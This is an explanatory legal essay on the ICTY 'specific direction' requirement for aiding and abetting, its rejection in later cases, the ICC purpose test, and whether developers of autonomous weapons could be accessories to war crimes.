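# The ICTY "specific direction" standard for aiding and abetting, and its bearing on developers of AI weapons

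## What did the Perišić judgment require before a supplier could be convicted?

Aiding and abetting is criminal responsibility for helping or encouraging a crime that someone else commits. International prosecutors use it against people far from the violence, such as an official who ships ammunition to an army that shells a city. A case against a supplier of weapons, or of software for weapons, would probably start with aiding and abetting too. Specific direction is the requirement that the assistance be aimed at the crimes themselves, and not just at the general activities of the people who committed them. Judges in The Hague insisted on this requirement in 2013 and rejected it less than a year later.

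The UN Security Council set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993 to try people for atrocities in the wars that followed Yugoslavia's break-up. Five-judge benches of its Appeals Chamber made the final rulings. In *Prosecutor v. Momčilo Perišić* (2013), one bench acquitted a general who had armed the Bosnian Serbs, because the evidence did not show "specific direction", meaning that his aid was specifically directed at their crimes. IRMCT's *Specific direction*, a case-law digest kept by the tribunal's successor body, records that a different bench rejected this requirement in January 2014. The International Criminal Court applies its own statute, whose test for accessories concerns their purpose.

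### The elements, and a phrase from 1999

A conviction for aiding and abetting requires that someone else, the principal, committed a crime. The accessory's conduct, or actus reus, is practical help, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on that crime. For the mental part, or mens rea, the accessory must know that the help assists the crime and be aware of the crime's essential elements, but need not want the crime to happen. Prosecutors do not have to prove a plan or an agreement, and the principal need not know about the help. They also do not have to prove that the crime would have failed without the help, according to the legal reference service Case Matrix Network.

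The words "specifically directed" come from the tribunal's first trial, that of Duško Tadić. He was, according to IWPR's *Tadic Case* (1999), the first person since Nuremberg to face war crimes charges before an international court. He belonged to an armed group that attacked the Bosnian village of Jaskići in June 1992, and five men died there. The appeal judges convicted him of the killings on a theory of common purpose, later known as joint criminal enterprise. Under this theory, members of a group are responsible for the crimes they planned together and for others that they could foresee and willingly risked.

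The judges of the ICTY (1999) spent more than forty paragraphs on the common purpose theory, then added one to distinguish it from aiding and abetting. An aider and abettor carries out "acts specifically directed to assist, encourage or lend moral ..." to a certain specific crime, while a member of a common purpose need only do things that "in some way" further the plan. The mental requirement is stricter for the member, who must intend the crime or the plan, whereas the aider needs only knowledge. The phrase "specifically directed" was therefore first used to draw this comparison, and the judges did not have to decide whether any particular help satisfied it, because they convicted Tadić as a participant in the plan.

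### The general and the army he supplied

Momčilo Perišić became Chief of the General Staff of the Yugoslav Army, its most senior officer, on 26 August 1993. In neighbouring Bosnia, the Bosnian Serb army under Ratko Mladić was besieging Sarajevo. In July 1995 it took Srebrenica, and some eight thousand Bosniaks died in the massacre that followed. Yugoslavia had decided to support Mladić's army before Perišić took office. The Supreme Defence Council, where the presidents of Yugoslavia, Serbia and Montenegro made the final decisions, continued the policy and gave him the legal authority to administer it.

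The ICTY judges reviewed a very large amount of aid, much of it free of charge, including rifles, machine guns, cannons, grenades, rocket launchers, mines, mortar shells, fuel, training and help with communications. The Yugoslav Army also lent soldiers to the Bosnian Serbs. Perišić persuaded the Council to create the 30th Personnel Centre to administer these soldiers, who continued to receive Yugoslav salaries, housing and medical benefits. Some of them held high rank in the Bosnian Serb army.

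On 6 September 2011 a trial chamber, with Judge Moloto dissenting, convicted Perišić of aiding and abetting murder, persecution, inhumane acts and attacks on civilians in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. It found that the aid had a substantial effect on the crimes and that he knew it assisted them. It also convicted him as a superior, for failing to punish soldiers who shelled Zagreb in May 1995, and imposed a single sentence of 27 years. (The appeal judges later threw out the Zagreb convictions too, on the separate ground that he lacked effective control over the men.)

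The case raised concerns about ordinary military alliances at both trial and appeal. During closing arguments at trial, Judge Moloto compared Perišić with NATO commanders who kept supplying Afghan security forces while aware of crimes by those forces. The case note *Prosecutor v. Perišić* (2013), published by the American Society of International Law, reports the exchange but calls the likeness superficial, because the Afghan crimes were on a far smaller scale and the Bosnian Serb army had made crimes against civilians part of its strategy. At the appeal hearing, Perišić himself asked the judges to consider what his case would mean for chiefs of staff around the world.

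On 28 February 2013, the Appeals Chamber acquitted Perišić on every count and ordered his immediate release. The vote on the aiding and abetting charges was four to one.

### How the majority read the earlier cases

The trial chamber had not considered whether the aid was specifically directed at the crimes, because it thought the 2009 appeal judgment in *Mrkšić and Šljivančanin* had settled the question. The Appeals Chamber stated in that case that specific direction "is not an essential ingredient" of the actus reus. The Appeals Chamber majority in *Perišić* therefore had to explain why that statement did not rule out the requirement.

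The majority began from the 1999 definition and argued that no later bench had found good reason to depart from it. Many judgments repeated its wording, and others used near-equivalents such as "specifically aimed". Where a judgment did not mention direction, the majority said, the judges had usually not been attempting a complete definition. The majority conceded one exception, the Delalić judgment of 2001. They answered it by citing *Blagojević and Jokić*, a 2007 judgment in which the judges had explained that a finding of direction is often implicit in a finding that practical help had a substantial effect.

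Given that background, the judges thought the 2009 statement looked like a slip. It came in a discussion of the mental element, did not affect the outcome, and cited only *Blagojević and Jokić*, which they read as keeping direction as an element. They reasoned that a bench that meant to overturn its own case law would have acknowledged the change and argued for it.

This is a reasonable way to handle a stray sentence, but it is harder to reconcile with *Lukić and Lukić*, a December 2012 judgment in which the Appeals Chamber reexamined the 2009 statement and found no cogent reason to depart from it. The majority replied that the 2012 bench had also quoted the 2007 explanation with approval, and so must have thought the two compatible.

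*What a Yugoslav War Crimes Acquital Means for Charles Taylor*, by the Open Society Justice Initiative, counts 34 earlier appeal judgments that the majority drew on. Fourteen repeated the 1999 wording, five used a formula that the majority treated as equivalent, and fourteen did not mention direction. The group criticizes the majority more sharply for mostly comparing recitals of the law, which are often boilerplate, without examining how each bench had applied it. Two of the five appeal judges made much the same criticism. Judge Liu found only one earlier case in which the Appeals Chamber had expressly applied the requirement, and Judge Ramaroson found only one, a different case, that came close.

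### Why distance mattered

In the majority's view, direction had always been an element, and nobody had discussed it because earlier defendants had been close to the crimes. One had guarded seven Muslim men and kept them from escaping, and another had interrogated prisoners while others abused them. The majority wrote that direction is "self-evident" when an accessory is present at the scene and makes a substantial contribution, and that a court can then find it without saying so.

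The ICTY majority described direction as the "culpable link" between the assistance and the crime. They held that when the accessory is remote from the crime, proof of the other elements may not establish that link, so the court must consider direction explicitly. An accessory can be remote in distance or time. As an example of remoteness in time, they cited *Kupreškić*, in which a man had unloaded weapons six months before the attack he was alleged to have assisted, which made it less likely that the weapons were meant for that attack. They considered Perišić remote because the two armies were independent of each other and based in different regions, and because the trial chamber had pointed to no evidence that he was present when anyone planned or committed the crimes.

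In a footnote, the Appeals Chamber expressly said that courts could still convict remote accessories, provided they explained how the evidence proved direction. But the two-track rule was new, as Judge Ramaroson objected. Earlier judgments had accepted that an accessory could act far from the crime, without attaching any extra condition. She thought the real difficulty with distance was proving knowledge, because it is much harder to infer what a man knows when he is in an office in another country than when he is standing at the scene.

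### Goods with lawful uses, and the Zyklon B case

In the passage most important for suppliers, the ICTY majority said that in most cases "general assistance which could be used for both lawful and unlawful activities" will not be enough on its own to prove direction. The prosecution also needs evidence of a direct link between the aid and the particular crimes. This rule covers rifles and mortar shells as well as fuel, since an army can use all of them lawfully.

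To illustrate such a link, the majority cited in a footnote a British military trial held in Hamburg in March 1946. Bruno Tesch owned a firm that supplied Zyklon B, a prussic acid gas for killing vermin, and the SS was a customer. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947), a former bookkeeper testified that he had seen a travel report in which Tesch recorded a conversation with army leaders about killing Jews with the gas. By the bookkeeper's account, Tesch had proposed releasing it in an enclosed space, as he did to kill vermin, and had undertaken to train SS men in the method. Tesch denied this. His counsel argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was not a war crime in any event. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death and acquitted the firm's senior technician, Joachim Drosihn.

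According to the *Perišić* footnote, the training turned a trade in pesticide into complicity. The trial record only partly supports that reading. The charge was that the men had supplied the gas "well knowing" its use. The Judge Advocate, who advised the court on the law, did not mention direction but told the court to be sure of three facts: that Zyklon B had killed the victims, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for.

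Weinbacher's conviction is hard to explain unless knowingly supplying the means is itself a crime. The evidence did not connect him with any training, and the Judge Advocate conceded that there was no direct evidence even of his knowledge. The prosecution asked the court to infer that knowledge from the way the firm worked and from his control of the business while Tesch travelled. The size of the orders would not have settled the point, since his counsel argued that killing people took so little gas, compared with delousing, that the difference would have gone unnoticed. Drosihn's acquittal depended on whether he had power over the deliveries, because the Judge Advocate advised that no knowledge could make him guilty if he could neither influence nor prevent them.

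### What the evidence against Perišić lacked

The majority then reviewed the evidence afresh under this standard. Implementing the Council's policy did not in itself excuse Perišić. He could be guilty if the policy was tied to crimes, if he had carried out a general policy in a way that directed aid to crimes, or if he had gone outside the policy to help commit them.

Judge Theodor Meron, reading out the ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Momčilo Perišić* (2013), said the first of these could be proved by showing either that the Bosnian Serb army was an entirely criminal organisation or that the Council had targeted its aid at the crimes. The majority found neither. The trial chamber had called the army's strategy "inextricably linked to" crimes against civilians, but it had not found that everything the army did around Sarajevo and Srebrenica was criminal. The majority called it "an army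 fighting a war". The Council's members discussed quantities, salaries and unauthorised deliveries in the transcripts, with no sign of a policy to assist crimes.

The first of these tests is extremely hard to meet, because hardly any organisation exists solely to commit crimes. The case note *Prosecutor v. Perišić* quotes the legal scholar James Stewart's remark that even members of the Gestapo sometimes obeyed the law and drove on the correct side of the road. A prosecutor would therefore nearly always have to look for evidence about the aid itself.

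The ICTY majority found nothing in Perišić's own conduct to show that he had specifically directed aid to crimes. He refused requests that came outside official channels and urged the Council to punish officers who granted them. Seconded soldiers received benefits modelled on those for soldiers at home. Some supplies reached units that committed crimes, but others went across Bosnia, and the prosecution had not proved that bullets and shells recovered at the crime scenes came from Yugoslavia.

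The two strongest parts of the prosecution case were the volume of the aid and Perišić's knowledge of the crimes. The majority accepted both as circumstantial evidence of specific direction. But a court may convict on circumstantial evidence only when guilt is the sole reasonable inference, and the majority thought it was also reasonable to infer that he meant to support the general war effort while perhaps knowing about the crimes. The volume of aid was relevant to whether it had a substantial effect on the crimes, and his knowledge was relevant to the mental element, but the prosecution still had to prove specific direction separately. The majority added that commanders could not escape liability by using a puppet force to commit atrocities, because an officer who really controls such a force can be held responsible for its actions.

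### The judges who wrote separately

Judge Liu would have upheld the convictions. He thought the Appeals Chamber had never applied specific direction rigorously, so requiring it now raised the threshold for liability and risked letting people who knowingly facilitate the worst crimes go free. He relied on the trial chamber's finding that the aid "sustained the very life line" of the Bosnian Serb army. Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, had admitted that nothing would happen without Serbia. Judge Liu also doubted that the new test led to an acquittal, given how large, important and continuous the help had been. This objection is serious because a supplier who keeps a whole army running cannot easily claim to support only its lawful activities if the army's method of war includes attacking civilians.

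The judges voted four to one to acquit Perišić, but split three to two on whether specific direction was a separate element of aiding and abetting. Judge Ramaroson joined the acquittal but rejected the separate element, because she thought that whether an act was directed at a crime depended on the accused's mental state. She read the majority's findings as meaning that Perišić was not aware that his acts assisted the crimes. The majority had not found this. They said that he may well have known of the crimes, and they did not overturn the trial chamber's conclusion that he knew his aid assisted them.

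Even two of the three, Judges Meron and Agius, had reservations about where the rule belonged. They wrote in a joint opinion that, had they not been bound by precedent, they would have considered placing direction in the mental element. They noted that much of the evidence for direction, such as Perišić's remarks to the Council, is evidence of his state of mind, and they thought the question of what he aimed at fitted logically within the existing mens rea requirement. But that requirement is knowledge, and a person can know that a shipment will help a crime without sending it for that purpose. If direction means only knowledge, it adds nothing, and the trial chamber's findings were enough to convict. If it means more, the prosecution has to prove something close to purpose, which the 1999 definition did not require for aiding and abetting.

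## Why was specific direction rejected, and what must be proved now?

Appeal judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone were the first to reject the requirement. The UN and the government of Sierra Leone had set up the court to try crimes from that country's civil war. Its trial judges had convicted Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, of aiding and abetting crimes by the rebels he supplied. His lawyers argued on appeal that the prosecution had to prove specific direction because Taylor, like Perišić, had been far from the crimes.

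On 26 September 2013 the appeal judges rejected this argument and upheld the conviction. *Losing Direction*, an article by Coco and Gal on the dispute, reports that the judges noted they had no duty to follow the ICTY. They found no requirement of specific direction in their own statute or in customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states because they follow it in the belief that it is law. They thought the *Perišić* majority had followed certain ICTY precedents without applying customary law, and they doubted that even those precedents supported the result. They also said that a defendant's location is legally irrelevant.

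### Precedent and custom in *Šainović*

The ICTY itself reversed course on 23 January 2014, in the appeal of Nikola Šainović and three other men convicted of crimes committed in Kosovo in 1999. The standard for aiding and abetting mattered to one of them, General Vladimir Lazarević, who had commanded the Yugoslav Army's Priština Corps while soldiers drove civilians from their homes. The bench faced conflicting appeal judgments, with those of 2009 and 2012 on one side and *Perišić* on the other. Under the tribunal's rules, it had to follow one side or depart from both for cogent reasons.

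The majority relied first on precedent. They reviewed the appeal judgments of the ICTY and its sister tribunal for Rwanda and found none before *Perišić* in which judges had applied an independent requirement of specific direction to the facts. The judges had consistently required a substantial contribution. The 2009 bench had therefore changed nothing and had no need to justify a change. This answers the *Perišić* majority's point that a bench overturning its own case law would have said so.

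Both majorities read much the same judgments, but one gave more weight to the wording and the other to what the judges had done. The second method is better, because a requirement that no court has ever had to find proved is hardly an element of the crime. The *Perišić* majority explained that earlier judgments had not discussed specific direction because the defendants were close to the crimes. Coco and Gal test this explanation against two of the cases the majority listed. Radoslav Brđanin, a Bosnian Serb politician, was not present where the crimes took place, and the judges convicted him largely for a regional policy of disarming and resettling non-Serbs. Radislav Krstić was not at the killing sites at Srebrenica either, and the troops and equipment under his authority could have served lawful warfare. Neither bench discussed specific direction. One can still call both men "proximate"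 because they held authority in the area, but proximity in that sense has little to do with distance.

The second ground was customary law. According to ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Jovica Stanišić, Franko Simatović* (2015), the *Šainović* judges examined trials from after the Second World War and found none that required specific direction as a distinct element. They also found no general, uniform practice of requiring it in national law, and no support for it in the ICC Statute or in a 1996 draft code by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The draft code refers to assisting "directly and substantially", and one commentator took "directly" as a hint of specific direction. Coco and Gal reply that the Commission's commentary explains the phrase as help that facilitates a crime "in some significant way", which describes the effect of the help rather than its aim.

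The survey of national law is less conclusive. It shows that states do not agree on specific direction, but also that they do not all accept knowledge as the mental element. Simatović later argued that customary international law requires purpose, citing the ICC Statute and decisions of American courts. The legal scholar Jens Ohlin, who is sceptical of specific direction, concedes in *Specific Direction Again*, a December 2015 post on the blog Opinio Juris, that there is evidence for a knowledge standard and for a purpose standard.

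The *Šainović* majority concluded that *Perišić* was in "direct and material conflict" with both precedent and customary law, and returned to the test of substantial effect and knowledge. Judge Tuzmukhamedov dissented but declined to take a position on specific direction. He thought the case could be decided without it because Lazarević had been stationed in Kosovo and so was not remote. The majority answered, in a footnote in the IRMCT digest, that Lazarević had regularly inspected his troops but that the trial chamber had not placed him at the crime sites. The parties disputed whether that made him remote, and the tribunal could in any event rule on legal questions of general significance.

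The dissent has some force because the facts differed from those in *Perišić*, although Summers (2015), in *Prosecuting Generals for War Crimes*, calls them "nearly identical". Lazarević commanded a corps in the province where the crimes took place, while Perišić supplied a separate army in another country. The *Šainović* judges therefore rejected the requirement in a case that might have had the same outcome if they had applied it.

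### What the reversal changed for the defendants

Eleven days after *Šainović*, the prosecution asked the Appeals Chamber to reconsider Perišić's acquittal, arguing that it rested on an error of law. *Momčilo Perišić's Response to Motion for Reconsideration Filed by the Prosecution* (ICTY, 2014) replied that the tribunal had no power to reopen a final judgment, as it had held in 2006. It argued that a disagreement between two benches of equal rank did not prove that the first had made a clear error, and that the tribunal should not apply a later, harsher reading of the law to a man already acquitted. It also noted that in July 2013 the prosecution had relied on the *Perišić* analysis to oppose a similar request from a convicted man. The Appeals Chamber refused the request in March 2014, so Perišić remains acquitted under a rule that the tribunal no longer accepts.

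Jovica Stanišić headed Serbia's State Security Service for most of the war, and Franko Simatović was a senior officer in it. A trial chamber acquitted both in May 2013, three months after *Perišić*. It went further than the *Perišić* majority by making substantial effect depend on specific direction, and it found no substantial effect because the evidence did not establish direction. On 9 December 2015 the Appeals Chamber held, by three votes to two, that this was an error. Stanišić argued that the error made no difference because the trial judges had considered everything relevant to the effect of his help. The majority replied that the trial judges might have found a substantial effect without the extra condition, and it ordered a retrial.

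Ohlin complains that the ICTY majority's analysis of specific direction fills a single paragraph and merely reports that an earlier bench had rejected it. He also thinks the composition of the bench settled the result in advance. Judges Liu and Ramaroson, who had both opposed treating specific direction as a separate element in *Perišić*, were in the majority, and Judge Agius, who had supported it, dissented. The tribunal had no procedure for all its appeal judges to sit together and resolve such a split. The bench also denied Simatović the benefit of the more lenient rule because, it reasoned, specific direction had never been part of customary law, even though the trial judges had followed the most recent appeal judgment in applying it.

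The ICTY's successor body retried both men and in 2021 convicted them of aiding and abetting crimes in the Bosnian town of Bosanski Šamac, sentencing each to 12 years. In 2023 its appeal judges held them responsible as members of a joint criminal enterprise instead, for crimes in more places, and raised each sentence to 15 years.

### Would the requirement have been a useful limit?

Specific direction could still be a good rule even if it lacks legal authority. Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, defended it in a June 2013 post on the blog Opinio Juris, *Why the ICTY's "Specifically Directed" Requirement Is Justified*. He was concerned about organisations that do both lawful and unlawful things. Under the knowledge test, he argued, anyone aware of the unlawful part cannot safely give the organisation any help, because some of that help may facilitate crimes despite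 every precaution.

Heller used the example of Syria, where the British government was considering arming the rebels and the CIA had already facilitated shipments from Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Much of the rebels' fighting was lawful, but investigators had documented numerous war crimes by rebel groups, and officials in London and Washington could not have missed the reports. Heller thought that without specific direction, those officials would be accessories to any crime their weapons facilitated, even if they did all they could to assist only lawful operations. He was sympathetic to the view of James Stewart, a critic of the *Perišić* judgment, that direction concerns the mental element. But the tribunal had already set that element at knowledge, so any limit had to come from the conduct element. He added that judicial creativity is easier to defend when it protects defendants than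 when it exposes them to new liability.

Marko Milanović, replying under the post, accepted that the law needs such a line but argued that specific direction cannot draw it without being arbitrary. He wrote that ethnic cleansing in Bosnia and Croatia was the point of the war, not an unfortunate risk of helping one side. Heller agreed that the test works badly for an organisation engaged primarily in unlawful acts.

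Coco and Gal think the ordinary elements already protect suppliers, who are guilty only if their weapons contributed substantially to an actual crime and they were aware of the likely use. They also object to giving weight to possible lawful uses, since almost no help is useful only for crime. For example, a violent friend who has just left jail and wants quick money could in theory use a borrowed gun in self-defence. In 2007, the Appeals Chamber considered a similar argument from Dragan Jokić, a Bosnian Serb officer who had sent engineering equipment to execution sites knowing it would be used to dig mass graves. He argued that his help could have had a lawful purpose. The judges treated any concern he had for public health as a motive, which made no difference to his guilt.

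These limits restrict liability more than Heller acknowledges. The accessory must know that the help assists a crime and must be aware of that crime's essential elements, but Heller writes as if knowing that an organisation commits crimes were enough. An official who knows only that some rebels somewhere have shot prisoners may not meet that standard. A harder case is the supplier who knows that part of every shipment will be fired at civilians, cannot prevent it, and sends the shipment to support the lawful fighting. Under the knowledge test, this supplier is guilty if the help has a substantial effect on the crimes. Coco and Gal accept that result and Heller does not, and neither precedent nor custom can settle which of them is right about blame.

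### The purpose test at the ICC

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is not bound by either ICTY position on specific direction, because it applies its own statute. Article 25(1) of that statute limits its jurisdiction to natural persons, so prosecutors can charge a company's director or engineer but not the company.

Article 25(3)(c) applies to anyone who helps with a crime or an attempted crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Such help expressly includes "providing the means". Summers traces the purpose wording to the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, and treats it as a third approach beside those of *Perišić* and *Šainović*. Coco and Gal describe two ways to read it. Under the first, the accessory must share the principal's state of mind. Under the second, which they take from the American lawyer David Scheffer, the wording was a diplomatic compromise that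 either requires only knowledge or lets judges infer purpose from the fact that someone helped while knowing the likely result.

The trial judges in *Bemba et al.* (2016) adopted neither reading. They convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former Congolese vice-president then on trial at the ICC, and four associates of corruptly influencing witnesses or helping to do so. One of the four, Fidèle Babala, was an accessory who had arranged payments to witnesses. The judges distinguished an accessory's attitude to his own help from his attitude to the principal's offence. He must give the help in order to facilitate the offence, and merely knowing that it will do so is not enough. But he need not want the offence for its own sake. A person who pays a witness to make a bribery scheme work satisfies the test even if he would rather the witness had needed no bribe.

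ICC judges have been less consistent about how much effect the help must have. In 2012, the court's first trial judgment, *Lubanga*, indicated that accessories must have a substantial effect on the crime, but Summers points out that this remark did not affect the outcome. The *Bemba et al.* trial judges found no minimum threshold in the statute, although the help had to further the offence in some way. A 2025 judgment required even less.

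### How the judges found purpose in *Ngaïssona*

Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona is a former sports minister of the Central African Republic. In 2013 the Seleka, a mostly Muslim rebel coalition, ousted the country's president. Militias known as the anti-balaka then fought the Seleka and attacked Muslim civilians. Ngaïssona was the militias' self-declared political coordinator, according to Human Rights Watch's *Central African Republic* (2025). On 24 July 2025 the ICC convicted him on 28 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 12 years. Journalists for Justice reported that the prosecution had asked for at least 20.

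The judges rejected the prosecution's main theory, that Ngaïssona had committed the crimes jointly with others, and convicted him only as an accessory, for financing the militia, supporting its logistics and acting as its political front man. Heinze reports in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* that they followed *Bemba et al.* in applying the purpose requirement to the accessory's help, without requiring that he wanted each crime to happen. They thought it enough that he knew of the militia's violent anti-Muslim agenda. They also found him fully aware that its members would commit murder, forcible transfer and persecution in the ordinary course of events. Judge Kovács dissented on this part of the reasoning.

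The defence argued that some of the money was closer to humanitarian aid than to financing an armed struggle, and had no direct link to specific hostile acts. The judges declined to add a special test for such neutral help and applied the elements in the statute. They found that the defendant's support had a positive effect on crimes during the attack on the capital, Bangui, but said that the law did not require them to assess whether it had any effect. Heinze objects that assistance becomes a vague idea without some threshold, and would at least ask whether the help increased the risk of a crime.

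This reasoning brings purpose close to knowledge, at least where the group's agenda is itself criminal. In *Perišić*, large-scale aid and knowledge of the crimes were not enough to convict. But the ICC might treat an outside supplier, such as a truck seller, differently from Ngaïssona, who was a leader of the movement he funded. The parties also had the right to appeal, as the Coalition for the ICC noted after the verdict, and one trial chamber's reading does not bind later ones.

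### Contributing to a group's crime

A supplier who does not meet the purpose test may still be liable under Article 25(3)(d), which covers anyone who "in any other way" contributes to a crime by a group of people acting with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, and the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or criminal purpose, or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Heller cites the knowledge alternative as proof that the ICC accepts knowledge as enough for liability when someone helps a criminal organisation.

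The ICC convicted Germain Katanga on that alternative in March 2014. He was a militia leader in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where fighters attacked the village of Bogoro in February 2003 and killed civilians. The judges found that he had helped to obtain weapons and pass them on to the militia. They did not find that he controlled the fighters, so they could not convict him as a principal. Enemy soldiers had a camp in Bogoro, so the weapons had a lawful use. But the militia meant to wipe out the village's Hema civilians too, and Katanga knew it.

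The majority required the contribution to be significant, meaning that it influenced whether or how the crime occurred. The contribution also had to be connected to the crime, not just to the group's general activities. This second condition resembles specific direction, but it concerns the effect of the help rather than where the helper aimed it. Judge Van den Wyngaert dissented, partly because the majority had changed the legal basis of the charges late in the trial. Katanga was sentenced to 12 years in prison, and both sides later dropped their appeals.

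### The same supplier under four tests

Suppose a dealer sells shells to an army, knowing that its gunners will fire some of them at civilians, and wants only to be paid. Under *Šainović* he would be guilty if the shells had a substantial effect on the crimes. Under *Perišić* he would probably be acquitted, because shells have lawful uses and nothing ties his sales to the unlawful ones. He might also be acquitted under Article 25(3)(c), but because he did not sell the shells in order to facilitate the crimes.

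The purpose test and the specific direction requirement do not always protect the same people. Purpose must be proved even for a helper at the scene, where the *Perišić* majority thought direction was self-evident. A distant supplier who secretly hopes for massacres may have the necessary purpose even if he sends only general supplies, which would not be enough on their own to prove direction.

| Test | Contribution | Mental element | The dealer who wants only payment |
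|---|---|---|---|
| *Perišić* (2013) | Substantial effect, and specific direction towards the crimes | Knowledge that the help assists the crime | Not guilty without evidence linking his sales to the crimes |
| *Šainović* (2014) | Substantial effect | Knowledge that the help assists the crime | Guilty |
| ICC Article 25(3)(c) | Assistance, with no settled minimum effect | Purpose of facilitating the crime, and awareness that it will occur in the ordinary course of events | Not guilty, unless judges infer the purpose from what he knew |
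| ICC Article 25(3)(d) | Significant contribution, according to *Katanga*, to a crime by a group with a common purpose | Intentional contribution, with either the aim of furthering the group's criminal activity or purpose, or knowledge that it intends the crime | Guilty if the gunners form such a group and he knows that they intend the crime |

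## Can someone who builds an autonomous weapon be an accessory to a war crime?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its developer helps determine those targets in advance by writing the software, selecting the training data or defining what counts as a target, whereas a dealer who sells shells leaves the gunners to choose where to fire them. This brings the developer closer to the attack than an ordinary supplier. It also leaves less of the decision to the soldier who activates the weapon, and the developer can be an accessory only if that soldier, or someone else, commits a crime.

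### When nobody commits a crime

Antonio Coco argues in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (2026) that a prosecution could fail because aiding and abetting requires a crime, and a crime requires a person with the necessary mental state. If a fully autonomous system carries out all the prohibited conduct, there is no crime to assist, unless the law treats machines as legal persons capable of intent. Coco rejects that idea, as most scholars do, because a machine has no guilty mind and punishing it would achieve nothing. Charging the developer with contributing to a group's crime under Article 25(3)(d) of the ICC Statute would not solve the problem, because the provision refers to a "group of persons".

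A commander might send an autonomous weapon into a village to kill the civilians there. *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Winter, 2021) treats this as a straightforward case in which the weapon is only a tool. The commander is the principal, and a developer who supplied the weapon knowing of the plan could be an accessory under the knowledge test.

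Coco gives a harder example, in which a general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city although he knows it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. He is under pressure to get results and dismisses the concerns. The weapon then misidentifies a school and kills dozens of children and teachers. The general did not want to kill them, but he knowingly took that risk.

Whether he is guilty depends on which law the court applies. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty protecting victims of war, makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully". ICTY judges held that this includes recklessness, which means foreseeing an unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. The ICC Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Many scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough under the Statute, according to a 2022 report on autonomous weapons by Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin for SIPRI,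 a peace research institute in Stockholm.

A developer who knew everything the general knew could therefore be assisting a principal under the ICTY's case law, but not at the ICC. Without a principal, the ICC judges would not consider the developer's purpose.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a mistaken strike breaks the rule against attacking civilians. Abhimanyu Jain argues that a reasonable and honest mistake does not. Gaeta and Bo, who describe his argument in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 2023 journal issue on autonomous weapons, lean the other way because the rule has no exception for mistakes. Even if they are right, a breach makes a state responsible but does not by itself make anyone a criminal.

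A dishonest developer can create the same gap. Suppose an engineer hides failed tests from the general, who then deploys the weapon in good faith. The general has committed no crime, so the engineer cannot be his accessory. The engineer might still be guilty as a principal, because the ICC Statute covers committing a crime through another person, even an innocent one. But the prosecution would have to prove that he meant the weapon to attack civilians or was aware that it would do so in the ordinary course of events. An engineer who hid the results to keep a contract may have had neither that intent nor that awareness. Winter expects such liability to be rare, since developers seldom have reason to want a weapon to break the law.

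### Years between the code and the crime

Developers often work in another country and finish their work years before an attack. Under *Perišić*, a court would have to consider specific direction explicitly, because such a developer is remote from the crime. Software that recognises military vehicles has obvious lawful uses, so the developer would probably be acquitted unless other evidence tied the work to particular crimes.

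*Šainović* rejected the specific direction requirement. Coco cites ICTY appeal judgments accepting that help can be remote from the crime in place and time, and concludes that a developer could be responsible despite being far removed from the weapon's use.

Winter, by contrast, rules out aiding and abetting in most, if not all, cases because developers are very unlikely to direct their work specifically towards a particular war crime. He relies on the phrase "specifically directed" from the 1999 *Tadić* judgment, but by 2021 the ICTY had rejected specific direction as a requirement. The phrase is also absent from Article 25(3)(c) of the ICC Statute, the provision he is discussing. His conclusion may still be right at the ICC, but because of the purpose test.

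The SIPRI report raises a separate problem with timing. Under the ICC's rules, the conduct in a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. The report suggests that this link could be hard to prove if the developer finished work before the conflict began. The objection seems weak if the developer is treated as an accessory, because the conduct that must be linked to the conflict is arguably the attack itself, and help can come before the crime it assists. It is stronger if the developer is treated as a principal, because the programming would then have to be part of the criminal conduct.

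The passage of time matters more in deciding what the developer knew. Winter points out that companies often write software without a particular use in mind, and that developing a weapon in anticipation of future wars is not in itself illegal. An engineer who finishes a targeting program in peacetime may not know who will use it, or against whom. If she learns of abuses five years later, her earlier work does not become a crime. She would run a greater risk of liability if she then sent the army an improved version. Staying silent would normally be criminal only if she had a legal duty to act.

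The prosecution must also show what difference one person's work made. Several teams or companies may have built parts of the weapon at different times and for different purposes. Commanders may also have changed its settings before the attack. Winter distinguishes people who work on functions such as navigation and fuel monitoring from those who work on the systems that can kill. If the weapon destroyed a school because its software classified the building as a barracks, the engineer who designed the classifier had a more obvious effect on the attack than the one who wrote the fuel monitor. But the classifier may have failed because someone else mislabelled the training images.

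### How much must a developer know?

The ICTY did not require an accessory to know exactly what the principal would do. In the 2004 *Blaškić* appeal, the judges accepted that a person can be guilty if he is aware that someone will probably commit one of several crimes, and one of those crimes then takes place. A developer who knows that a militia will use his drones either to kill prisoners or to bomb a market does not need to know which it will do, or when or where.

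This rule helps the prosecution when the user's plans are uncertain, but a mere possibility of crime is not enough. The developer must be aware that a crime is probable and must know its essential elements, including the principal's state of mind. A developer can therefore know that a weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people without knowing that someone will commit a crime with it. The ICC is stricter. Its judges have generally required a high degree of certainty that the crime will follow, and an accessory under Article 25(3)(c) must also act for the purpose of facilitating it.

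*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) criticizes the Israeli army's reliance on Lavender, software that recommends people as targets, despite a reported error rate of ten percent. If an autonomous weapon picked the wrong target in one attack out of ten, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in 22 attacks would be 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 percent. A developer who knows this error rate and expects thousands of attacks can be practically certain that some will hit the wrong people.

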